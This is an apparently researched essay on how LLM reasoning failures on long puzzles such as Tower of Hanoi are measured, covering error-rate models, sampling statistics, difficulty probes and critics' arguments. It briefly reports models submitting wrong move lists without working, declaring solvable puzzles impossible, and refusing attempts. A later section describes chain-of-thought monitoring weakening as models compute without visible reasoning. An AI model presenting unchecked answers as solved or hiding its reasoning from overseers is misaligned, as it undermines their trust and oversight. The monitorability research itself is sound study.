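After 0 successes in 25 runs, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on a model's true success rate is about 11 percent. A model with a true success rate of q fails all 25 runs with probability (1 − q)^25, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 11 percent. A two-sided 95 percent interval would reach 14 percent.

A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right would solve the 12-disk puzzle about once in 60 attempts. If each study ran 25 attempts, about two studies in three would record no successes and report that accuracy had collapsed to zero.

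| Runs | Highest true rate compatible with no successes | 95% interval if 48% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 30–67% |
| 100 | 3% | 38–58% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 41–55% |

These figures assume that the runs are independent, which may not be true even in a very large test. *The Deterministic Horizon* gave each model the same 5,000 sorting puzzles three times, at a temperature of zero. Accuracy still varied between passes as much as it would with about 600 independent puzzles. The paper attributes this to conditions that affect many answers at once, such as how a company's servers group requests. An interval that treated all 5,000 puzzles as independent would be about a third as wide as it should be.

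### First errors in the Apple data

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks. If it succeeded in all 25 attempts, its true success rate was at least 89 percent, by the same reasoning as for zero successes, and its error rate was at most about 0.4 percent per move. If that error rate stayed constant, the model would solve the 8-disk puzzle at least 37 percent of the time. But Shojaee and colleagues describe its accuracy as having collapsed by 8 disks, so a constant error rate doesn't fit.

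The position of the first error provides another test. If errors are rare, most failed runs contain only one, and it is about equally likely to fall anywhere. With 255 moves, the average is then near the middle, at move 128. A higher error rate brings it forward. For an error rate ε and a success rate s, the average position of the first error in failed runs is

1/ε − T × s/(1 − s).

| Disks | Moves | Average first error if ε = 0.001 | First error in the Apple study |
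|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | Move 123 | About move 40 or 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | Move 426 | About move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | Move 931 | Sometimes before move 50 |

Shojaee and colleagues give the 8-disk figure as about 40 in one appendix and about 50 in another. Any error rate low enough to fit a perfect score at 5 disks puts the average at move 107 or later.

When nearly every run fails, dividing 1 by the average position of the first error gives a rough error rate. This rate is about 2 percent with 8 disks, 1 percent with 10 and, if the early failures are typical, more than 2 percent with 12. So errors seem to have been several times as common in the larger puzzles as with 5 disks, although the rate doesn't rise steadily.

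Models failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10, so the size of the whole puzzle seems to matter from the start. If the error rate rose only as the list got longer, it would be the same over the first 50 moves of both puzzles. But extra disks alone don't necessarily make a single move harder. When Meyerson and colleagues supplied a rule and asked for one move per prompt, the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. Having to produce a very long list is a more likely cause of the earlier failures, but the Apple data can't confirm it.

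The positions are also approximate, and Shojaee and colleagues say that models "sometimes" failed earlier at 12 disks but don't give a count. Their plots don't separate illegal moves from lists that stop early, so an average of 40 or 50 may partly measure where Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped listing moves. The average could also combine runs that go wrong almost at once with runs that stay accurate for hundreds of moves.

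### Small errors that add up

A model's error rate can rise without any change in the procedure it follows. *A model of errors in transformers* reports that the constant-rate formula fits its data poorly and proposes another. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. The paper assumes that attention is always slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies build up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In a list that repeats the same few tokens, such as disk and peg numbers, the inaccuracies tend to add up rather than cancel out.

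The formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q that roughly counts the plausible wrong alternatives. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The c² makes accuracy stay high for longer and then fall faster than under a constant rate. Here are both formulas for an imaginary model that solves 96 percent of 5-disk puzzles, taking c as the number of moves:

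| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Errors that add up (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 96% | 96% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% | 54% |
| 7 | 127 | 85% | 17% |
| 8 | 255 | 71% | 5% |

Accuracy in the last column falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero over three disks, much as it did for the models in the Apple study, though the column isn't fitted to their scores. The value q = 2 is only the simplest case, and a larger q gives a steeper fall. With q = 4 and the same 96 percent at 5 disks, accuracy would be about 34 percent at 6.

 

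The paper's own tests cover eight tasks, with about 200 samples at each length, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fits the results well on most tasks, deviates systematically on some and fails completely on one. It doesn't explain why models would fail earlier with 12 disks than with 10. But it shows that a steep fall from a near-perfect score is compatible with a build-up of small errors.

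### The temperature-zero test

Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek R1 at a temperature of zero to rule out unlucky sampling, and its accuracy on two of the puzzles collapsed at smaller sizes than before.

| Puzzle | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 18.2% with 8 disks, collapse at 9 | Collapse at 8 disks |
| Blocks World | 44.1% with 4 blocks, collapse at 30 | Collapse at 4 blocks |

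R1 did not produce a perfect list at temperature zero, so a wrong token must have been the most likely one at some step. Suppose the right move has a probability of 40 percent at that step and a wrong one has 60. Random sampling then picks the right move in two runs out of five, while R1 at temperature zero fails every time. This would explain why randomness helped.

The test is less useful for locating the threshold, because each temperature-zero point is based on little more than one answer. R1 solved the 4-block puzzle in 44 percent of its ordinary runs, yet the temperature-zero result alone would suggest that R1 couldn't solve the puzzle at all.

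### A model's own earlier mistakes

Sinha and colleagues used a running-total task to isolate execution. The model looks up a number for each word and adds it to the total. Models without reasoning became less accurate as the task went on.

To find out why, the team rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. With every earlier total corrected, any remaining drop by turn 100 had to come from the length of the text. Very large models without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were then almost perfect at turn 100. When the team planted wrong totals, the same models became less accurate as the number of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

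Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong. Their training may have taught them to produce the right answer and not just a likely continuation. But the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers, so the wrong totals may have made no difference because the models didn't use them.

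The team then gave reasoning models the whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The last column shows the constant error rate that would produce each result.

| Model | Longest list | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
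| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could add the numbers in any order or in groups, which makes the task less sequential than it appears. They therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, where order matters. Reasoning again helped a great deal, and without it no model could multiply even two matrices.

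According to *LEAD*, Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse on Apple's puzzles to self-conditioning. But wrong moves in the final list can't be the cause, because Apple's scoring fails a solution at its first illegal move, and before that there are no illegal moves to imitate. Mistakes in the reasoning trace could still have caused the collapse in this way.

### The case for an architectural limit

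*The Deterministic Horizon* argues that the rising error rate comes from the design of transformers. In the paper's main task, models sort a list of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. The depth of each problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, from 1 to 60. The paper defines a model's horizon as the depth at which its accuracy falls to 50 percent. Across 12 models, the horizon ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen 2.5 7B to 31 for o3-mini. Seven other kinds of task, including tracking variables in code and planning database queries, gave similar horizons for the models tested on them.

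In the paper's formula, the error rate at step d is ε₀ + γ′d, so it starts at ε₀ and rises by γ′ with every step. Adding up the rates over m steps gives

chance of no error ≤ e^(−ε₀m − γ′m²/2), approximately.

For GPT-4o, ε₀ is 2 percent and γ′ is 0.1 percent. A constant rate of 3.1 percent would put the horizon in the same place, so the horizon alone can't distinguish the two. The rest of the curve can:

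| Depth | Constant rate of 3.1% | Rising rate | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| 22 | 50% | 51% | About 50% |
| 30 | 39% | 35% | 34% |
| 50 | 21% | 11% | Under 10% beyond this depth |

The paper's sample of 5,000 puzzles was large enough to reject a constant rate. With 25 runs per size, the margin of error at depth 30 would be about ±19 percentage points, far larger than the gap between the formulas.

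The evidence for a rising error rate is therefore good, but the evidence that architecture causes it is much weaker. The paper's explanation is that a model must use attention to find the current state of the list at every step, and that attention spreads more thinly as the text grows. In five open models, attention did spread out as the steps went on, and accuracy was lower where it was more spread out. But both change with the number of steps, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. By the paper's estimate, the measured spreading accounts for only about 11 percent of the rise in errors. The paper attributes the rest to weakening attention to the most important tokens, which it didn't measure.

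Under several assumptions, the paper also proves a bound on how much information attention can carry. For a model of roughly GPT-4o's size, the bound is about 18,000 bits, while recording the positions of 16 items takes about 44. The paper notes that the bound is therefore far too loose to explain the failures, and it leaves a rigorous link between the bound and the rising error rate as an open problem.

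The team got more direct evidence by training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,000 perfect solutions. Accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on puzzles of up to 10 swaps but by only 0.9 points on those of more than 20. A fixed ceiling would produce this pattern, but too little training might as well, and the team tried this on only one small model.

The paper also reports that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's width, the length of the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens. The evidence comes from only four models, and the paper acknowledges that their total size explains the pattern equally well. Two of the four horizons are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. By the paper's formula, a model with a horizon of 28 should solve at least about 37 percent of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B both have a reported horizon of 28,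 but they solved 25 and 28 percent.

A separate 2026 work with the same main title, *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested 12 other architectures on addition, proof checking and finding a path through a grid. It puts the horizon of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, at 19.5, while the square-root rule would predict about 9. This suggests that width alone doesn't set the horizon, though it doesn't refute the rule, because the tasks differ.

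The newest model in the sorting study was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and the study left out GPT-5. It ran OpenAI's reasoning models at medium effort and reports their horizons as lower bounds. It also limited visible answers to 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered some scores on the deepest puzzles. DeepSeek R1 had a horizon of 29 swaps on the sorting task, yet it added more than 100 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test and sometimes finished the 255 moves of the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi. R1 therefore doesn't have one fixed step limit that applies to every exact task.

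### Errors that come in clusters

In the sorting study, models made an error on 3.1 percent of steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9 percent of steps that followed an error. This may be self-conditioning, but the same pattern could arise if some puzzles were harder than others, because errors would cluster in the harder puzzles. Sinha and colleagues provide stronger evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because they planted the earlier errors themselves.

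Clustering also changes what an average error rate predicts. Mannem and colleagues say that the constant-rate formula gives an upper bound on success, because an error that makes the next one more likely can only lower the true success rate. But for a given average error rate, clustering makes success more likely than the formula predicts. Suppose a model gets each of two steps wrong 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both steps right 81 percent of the time. If they always occur together, it gets both right 90 percent of the time, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. To predict perfect solutions, a tester therefore needs the error rate among runs with no mistakes so far.

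### What to plot and report

That rate is easy to calculate for each part of a solution. Suppose 200 runs start a puzzle, 20 make their first error in moves 1 to 50, and another 60 make theirs in moves 51 to 100. The error rate is 20 out of 200, or 10 percent, for the first block and 60 out of 180, or 33 percent, for the second. If a run stops early or reaches the output limit, the tester removes it from the count at that point, and should report how many runs were removed this way. If models tend to stop just before a hard move, the calculated rate will be too low.

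The tester can compare these rates with the error rate on single moves that start from a correct position in a fresh prompt. *LEAD* measured this by collecting 50 answers for each move of Checker Jumping. With 13 checkers of each colour, that takes 9,750 answers per model. If errors rise along the full list but not in the fresh prompts, the length of the answer probably causes them. If both rise at the same moves, those moves are hard in themselves.

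A report should give the number of runs and a confidence interval for every point, including points where accuracy is zero. This matters most for the later parts of a solution, because fewer runs reach them without a mistake.

The type of error matters as well. In the sorting study's sample of failed attempts, 35 percent put items in the wrong position, 27 percent misapplied a swap, 21 percent declared success too soon, 11 percent got stuck in loops and 6 percent produced impossible lists. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model can fail without making an illegal move. With 8 disks, the smallest disk has to go to the middle peg first. A model that sends it to the third peg and then follows the procedure perfectly will make 255 legal moves and end with the stack on the wrong peg.

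A simulator should assign these labels, because written descriptions of errors can be unreliable. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of automatically generated reasoning problems, describes an attempt at the 7-disk Tower of Hanoi by the small model Qwen3-4B. It reports that the first 22 moves were correct and that move 23 illegally took disk 5 from the first peg to the third. In the shortest solution, disk 5 makes that move at move 16, so it would no longer have been on the first peg at move 23. Either the model had already left the shortest solution or the description is wrong. The model then made more invalid moves and declared the puzzle finished at move 63, which is the number of moves needed for 6 disks, not the 127 needed for 7.

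## Testing whether models can judge difficulty

A model can correctly state that the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks takes 1,023 moves, start writing them out, and make a mistake at about move 100. Either it didn't predict that it would fail, or it didn't act on that prediction. "Judging difficulty" covers at least three abilities, and each needs its own test.

| Ability | Example with the Tower of Hanoi | Test |
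|---|---|---|
| Stating a task's complexity | Each extra disk doubles the number of moves | Compare the answer with a proof or a measurement |
| Predicting its own success | "I would solve 8 disks about one time in ten" | Ask for the probability first, then run the attempts |
| Giving harder instances more work | More reasoning for 8 disks than for 5 | Measure the work at each size, and check whether more of it helps |

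A model can have any one of these without the others. The formula 2^N − 1 appears in many textbooks, so a model can know it without knowing how often it makes mistakes. A model that has learned it does badly on long lists could predict failure at 10 disks without being able to say how the number of moves grows with each added disk. And a model may write more about larger puzzles only because the prompt tells it to list every move.

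### Stating the complexity of a program

Programmers state complexity in big-O notation. O(n) means that, for large inputs, the running time grows at most in proportion to the input size n, and O(n²) means that it grows at most in proportion to n².

In *BigO(Bench)*, Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for the time complexity of Python programs people had written for programming contests. To get the correct answers, the team ran each program on larger and larger inputs and picked the growth curve that best fitted the running times. The test set has 640 solutions to 311 problems, and every problem has solutions in more than one complexity class.

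| What the score requires | Always answering O(n) | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| The right class for a solution | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| The right class for a problem's most efficient solutions | 68.5% | 75.4% |
| The right class for every kind of solution to a problem | 0% | 41.4% |

The best model was a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. On the most efficient solutions, four of the 14 models did worse than a program that always prints O(n). Always answering O(n) doesn't work for the measure in the last row, but that measure also makes the models look weaker than they are. There are about two solutions per problem, so a model with a 64 percent chance of getting each one right has about a 41 percent chance of getting both right.

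The answers used to score models are uncertain. In a sample of 125 programs, human labels matched the measured time class for 84 percent, so a model that analysed every program perfectly might still be marked wrong on about one in six.

Writing a program with a given time complexity was much harder than labelling a program's complexity. The same Llama model solved 70 percent of the problems when any correct program would do, but only 29 percent when the program also had to meet a complexity requirement. No model met all of a problem's required classes more than 6.5 percent of the time. Chambon and colleagues found that reasoning models could recognise the slower classes but kept writing the fastest solution when the prompt asked for a slower one. Adding an unnecessary sort to an O(n) program would have made it O(n log n).

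The team suspects that models have learned patterns of thought about complexity without really understanding it. But people rarely ask for a deliberately slow program, so the models may simply have had little practice at writing one. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by asking the model to state the complexity of the program it has just written. If the model was asked for an O(n log n) program but wrote an O(n) one and labels it correctly, it can tell the classes apart but didn't follow the instruction.

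Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests frontier models on a harder version, in which each program's output is the next one's input and the model has to give the complexity of the whole chain. Suppose the first program turns n numbers into a list of all n² pairs, and the second sorts its input. Sorting m items takes O(m log m) time, so sorting the pairs takes O(n² log n), a higher complexity than either program has on its own. Fang and colleagues exclude any chain whose overall complexity class matches that of its slowest program, so a model can't score by just naming that program's class.

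Their benchmark also covers bug repair, proofs and program comparison. They report that every frontier model became less accurate as tasks combined more parts. The steepest drop was from 94 percent accuracy with one part to 35 percent with three. If failures on each part were independent, accuracy with three parts would have been about 83 percent.

Naming a complexity class is also different from knowing how long a program will take. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) had 12 models predict the running times of tests from real software projects. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, but its predictions were still typically off by a factor of nearly four, while Claude Opus 4.7's were off by a factor of about 15. Most of the predictions were too high, and a wrong guess about the speed of the machine could explain part of that. But such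 a guess would multiply every prediction by the same factor, so it wouldn't explain why the models also underestimated the ratios between running times. When one test took 100 times as long as another, GPT-5.4's predictions typically differed by a factor of only 40.

The difference between the two skills is clearest in CWM, an open model from Meta trained partly on records of running programs. According to *CWM* (2025), it ranked second on the BigO(Bench) leaderboard for predicting time complexity. Yet it had the largest error of the 12 models on actual running times, partly because it output "0 milliseconds" in 247 cases, with a statement that it couldn't work out the figure.

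For a puzzle study, the easiest question of this kind is how the number of moves grows with N. A model may answer correctly for the ordinary Tower of Hanoi purely from memory. The version in which disks move only between neighbouring pegs is a better test because the familiar formula is wrong for it.

### Predicting its own success

To test self-prediction, the tester asks for the chance of a perfect solution in a separate prompt, before any attempt, and then runs the attempts. Here are the predictions of an imaginary model that gets 99 moves in 100 right:

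| Disks | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 73% |
| 7 | 85% | 28% |
| 8 | 75% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.003% |

The predictions are in the right order but far too high. A measure of order alone, such as AUROC, would score them as highly as perfectly accurate ones. The order is also easy to get right, because a model only needs to know that more disks make the puzzle harder. A tester should therefore compare the predicted and actual rates directly, and include instances of the same size that differ in difficulty, such as 10-disk puzzles that start at different distances from the goal. On existing benchmarks, models' estimates of their own success ranked problems less accurately than CIRCE's predictions did.

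A model that gives up on a puzzle because it is too long is also predicting that it would fail, and the tester can check that prediction by requiring a full attempt. The imaginary model above would solve the 10-disk puzzle in about 3 of 100,000 attempts, so giving up would be good judgement. If a model solves half the puzzles it first declined, it judged their difficulty poorly.

### Difficulty ratings inside the model

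A model may contain information about difficulty that never appears in its answers. For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a formula that tries to predict something from this list. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The tester fits the weights and the constant b to problems whose difficulty is known, then checks the formula on other problems. The formula is too simple to do much computation itself, so success suggests that the activations already contained information about difficulty in an accessible form.

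Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted probes to 60 models. They used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and scored the probes by the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual difficulty ratings.

| Problems | Source of the difficulty ratings | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC, a mathematics competition | People's results | 0.88 |
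| Codeforces, a programming contest site | People's results | 0.81 |
| GSM8K, school-level mathematics | Language models' results | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode how hard people find a problem better than how hard other models find it. The pattern is suggestive, but the two kinds of rating cover different sets of problems. Competition questions range from routine to very hard, while school questions vary much less in difficulty, and close ratings are harder to rank. Collecting both kinds of rating for the same problems would show whether the conclusion holds.

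The probes also don't measure a model's chance of success. On the AMC problems, the correlation was 0.84 for a model with half a billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 70 billion, though the larger model can surely solve far more of them. The activations seem to reflect how hard a problem looks, perhaps from its topic or phrasing, or from what the model has read about the competition.

A model may not use the information about difficulty in its activations, even if that information is accurate. The tester used the ratings to find the weights, and later layers of the network may not combine the activations in the same way. Lugoloobi and Russell cite earlier work in which models did badly when asked directly how difficult a problem was.

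To test whether the information affects behaviour, the researchers altered the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along the direction the probe had found. Pushing the activations towards "easy" made answers shorter and more often correct on problems of every difficulty. Pushing them towards "hard" made answers longer and mostly less accurate. On one problem, the unaltered model kept repeating the fragment "legitim", while the version pushed towards "easy" wrote some code and found the answer, 64.

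The direction therefore affects the model's behavior, but probably not by matching effort to difficulty. If it did, making hard problems look easy should have hurt performance. The direction may instead be related to how readily this model writes code or gets stuck in a loop. Anyone repeating the experiment should also push the activations by the same amount in random directions, to check that the effect is specific to this one.

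### Instances with no solution

A model that judges difficulty well should identify instances that are impossible to solve. The original Apple study included impossible River Crossing puzzles, which could have tested this if the scoring had accepted "no solution" as an answer.

A model that too readily calls problems impossible would do well on a test containing only impossible instances. Both o1-preview and o4-mini, for example, sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. The tester should therefore pair each impossible instance with a nearly identical solvable one and score the two together, as Zhang and colleagues did with logical formulas.

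Puzzles offer similar pairs. Six pairs of actors and agents can't cross the river in a boat for three, but they can in a boat for four. The Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks is solvable within a limit of 255 moves and impossible within 254. In Checker Jumping, these two positions are both three moves into the puzzle with two checkers of each colour:

| Position, from left to right | Solvable? |
|---|---|
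| Red, blue, red, blue, gap | Yes, in five more moves |
| Red, blue, gap, red, blue | No |

The second position still allows two moves, but after either one the player can make only one more move before getting stuck, so a model can't tell that the position is lost just by checking whether a legal move exists.

A correct verdict may also be a guess, or the model may have searched for a while and stopped without finding a solution. Asking for a reason helps to distinguish these cases. For the 254-move limit, a good reason is that the seven smaller disks must be moved twice, at 127 moves each time, and the largest disk once, for a total of 255.

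### Why reasoning gets shorter

Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote more reasoning tokens as puzzles grew, then fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly well below their output limits. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers interpret this drop as a sign of "a fundamental scaling limitation" in how these models reason.

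There are at least three more specific explanations, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What the short traces should contain | A follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives up | A remark that the puzzle is too long, and no full attempt | Insist on a full attempt |
| The model abbreviates | Correct moves, then something like "the pattern continues" | Ask it to carry on from the last move |
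| The model settles on a wrong answer | A complete but wrong solution, with little change afterwards | Point out the first illegal move |

On the Tower of Hanoi, the best-supported explanation for failure is that models give up. This accounted for most of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 failures that Igbinedion and colleagues classified. Giving up is hard to separate from abbreviating, because a model may describe the pattern and then not write out the moves. Apple required models to list every move during their reasoning, which made both more likely.

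Shojaee and colleagues favour the third explanation, at least for failed runs. They extracted the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its reasoning and checked each one with the simulator. On medium-sized puzzles, correct solutions tended to come after wrong ones. On the largest puzzles, the model often fixed on an early wrong solution and wasted the rest of its reasoning. But wasted tokens still add to a trace's length, so this doesn't explain why the traces got shorter. They also couldn't check o3-mini this way, though its traces shortened most steeply, because nobody outside OpenAI could read its reasoning.

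Average token use can also fall as puzzles get harder, even if the model uses more tokens on each serious attempt. Suppose a full attempt takes 20,000 tokens with 8 disks and 40,000 with 9, and giving up takes 5,000. If the model gives up on 10 percent of the 8-disk puzzles and 80 percent of the 9-disk ones, the average drops from 18,500 tokens to 12,000. A tester should plot the individual runs so that full attempts and abandoned ones appear as two groups.

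Reasoning less on the hardest puzzles may not be a fault. More work is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success, so a model that judged difficulty well would reason more as puzzles got harder, then stop once they were out of reach. In Apple's own comparison at equal amounts of computation, extra attempts didn't help the models solve the largest puzzles. A model would be at fault, though, if it gave a wrong list instead of saying that the puzzle was out of reach.

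Giving a model more attempts does not show whether a longer attempt would succeed, though. Wu and colleagues told models that stopped early to review their work and continue, and the same instruction would work here. If accuracy on 9 disks rises when the model has to continue, the model had stopped too soon. If accuracy stays at zero, stopping early did not lower it.

To find out whether more reasoning helps, the tester has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same instance, because comparing different problems mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of difficulty. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) finds that, for most models, longer reasoning time was correlated with lower success on tasks about formal languages, and concludes that methods based on longer reasoning are unlikely to overcome the models' limits.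 But models take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often, so the correlation would appear even if extra reasoning helped on every task. If anything, it suggests that models reason more when tasks are harder.

### Tokens as a measure of effort

All of this uses the number of written tokens to measure work, which is only approximate. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) shows a case where the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B wrote a lot of reasoning that brought it no closer to the answer, then most likely guessed. Models can also do work that they don't write down, and this problem is growing.

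The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people follow what a model is doing are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one test, they gave models mathematics problems to solve without any written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

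In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes. They found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts the next token of a text better. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Companies already work to lower perplexity because this generally improves models, so the trend is likely to continue.

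One such change is the looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) mentions reports that Astra works this way. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of written tokens stayed about the same on most tasks as the number of passes changed. A model that writes 10,000 tokens with four passes each makes 40,000 passes. If it wrote 8,000 tokens with eight passes each, it would make 64,000, so its visible reasoning would be 20 percent shorter while it did 60 percent more computation.

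Token counts remain useful for comparing problem sizes within one model if the number of passes and other settings stay fixed, because each token then takes roughly the same amount of computation. They are a poor guide across models, because two models can reach the same result with very different counts. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly.

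Companies also limit what testers can see. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a model used but shows only a summary of the reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models omit it by default. A tester can then see that reasoning got shorter with 9 disks but can't read the trace to learn whether the model gave up, abbreviated or settled on a wrong answer.

A useful control is to repeat the puzzles with reasoning turned off and ask for a short answer, such as the next move from a position in the middle of a solution. The answer has to be short because a model that writes out a full list of moves can use the earlier moves as its working. If the model gets the short answers right at 8 disks without writing any steps, a small number of reasoning tokens at that size is no evidence of a lack of effort.

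## Arguing from a threshold to a general limit

In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with 5 disks and almost never with 8. Shojaee and colleagues concluded from results like this that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning, and many readers dropped the "may". To get from the puzzles to that conclusion, someone has to add three premises:

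- The test didn't produce the failure. River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three breaks this premise, because the puzzle has no solution.
- The failure extends to other tasks. Otherwise the conclusion covers only four puzzles.
- Later models fail too. Otherwise it covers only a few products from early 2025.

The argument also needs a fixed meaning for "general". If a general reasoner must be able to carry out any known procedure at any length, a single collapse proves that a model doesn't qualify, but no person qualifies either. A collapse on four puzzles proves little if "general" means coping with many kinds of problem, as people do, unless the same failure also appears in other kinds of problem.

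### Marcus's case

The best-known version of the inference comes from Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (June 2025). He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it, and he took Apple's results to show that the newest models fail in the same way. He warned that a user who sees a model do well with 4 disks may wrongly conclude that it has built a general solution.

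Marcus called the failure embarrassing because the puzzle is easy to solve by other means. Herbert Simon solved it with AI in 1957, computer science students write programs for it in their first course, and the code is widely available online. A bright and patient seven-year-old can do it with practice. Marcus thought the chances that models like Claude or o3 would reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) were "truly remote".

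He draws two conclusions. The first, that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms", follows directly from the scores, since a solver that fails at 8 disks can't replace a program that never fails. The second, that these models are not a direct route to AGI, depends on all three premises.

Critics raised objections within days. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, answered them one by one.

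| Objection | Marcus's reply |
|---|---|
| People struggle with long puzzles too | We build machines to do what people can't, and AGI should be a step forward |
| The answers were too long to write | Partly true of the largest puzzles, but the 255 moves for 8 disks fit easily |
| An intern wrote the paper | She shared the lead with a colleague who has a PhD, and only the quality of the work matters |
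| Bigger models might do better | Perhaps, but nobody can know in advance how big is big enough |
| Models can solve the puzzles with code | Only sometimes, and the test was about whether they understand the puzzle unaided |
| Four puzzles are too few | Dozens of earlier papers point the same way |
| Everyone knew this already | Then why expect these models to lead to AGI? |

The arithmetic on output limits supports him at 8 disks. His most interesting reply, about bigger models, is that if a model can handle 6 disks and collapse by 8, users have to test everything, because success on a small case guarantees nothing about the next size. The scores support this, since results on small puzzles predicted results on larger ones poorly, even allowing for the extra moves. He puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at just under 80 percent with 7 disks. A constant error rate per move would then give about 64 percent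 with 8 disks, but the actual score was close to zero.

But this argument is about whether users can trust a model. Igbinedion and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly abandoned long puzzles, and a model that does this is just as unpredictable for its user as one that can't follow the procedure.

### Chan's and Goedecke's objections

The researcher Lawrence Chan reran part of the Hanoi test in June 2025. With 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then submitted a wrong list of moves without working it out. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, often refused to try. Chan thinks this shows good judgement, if anything. He doesn't say how many times each behaviour occurred.

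His broader complaint is that for sixty years critics have built toy problems, shown that neural networks fail on them and inferred fundamental limits. Many of the failures then went away with larger models and more research. In 2020, for example, GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers. He therefore asks anyone who claims a fundamental limit to support it with a strong empirical trend or a theorem that applies to real models. They should also explain why the limit hasn't stopped models from writing fluent English and working code, and why researchers' efforts to remove it will fail.

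Meeting these demands would require evidence that the failure extends and persists, which the Apple study didn't set out to collect. Chan's history is weaker as an argument that there is no limit, because overcoming earlier limits doesn't guarantee that models will overcome the next one. He accepts that models may have a real limit on carrying out hundreds or thousands of steps by hand, but he distinguishes this from being unable to reason.

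Chan also rejects the idea that a system either reasons or only matches patterns. People catch balls without solving equations, and anyone with limited time and memory relies on methods that worked before. The important question is how well those methods transfer to new problems, and one of his own observations suggests that they sometimes transfer poorly. Models did much better on River Crossing when it was presented under its common names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", than when it was presented with Apple's actors and agents. Sometimes their reasoning failed to reach the right answer but they gave it anyway, which he takes as a sign that they had memorised the solution.

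Sean Goedecke, in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), objects that puzzles are a poor test of reasoning, that the thresholds may not be fixed, and that a model that stops at some length may still have been reasoning up to that point.

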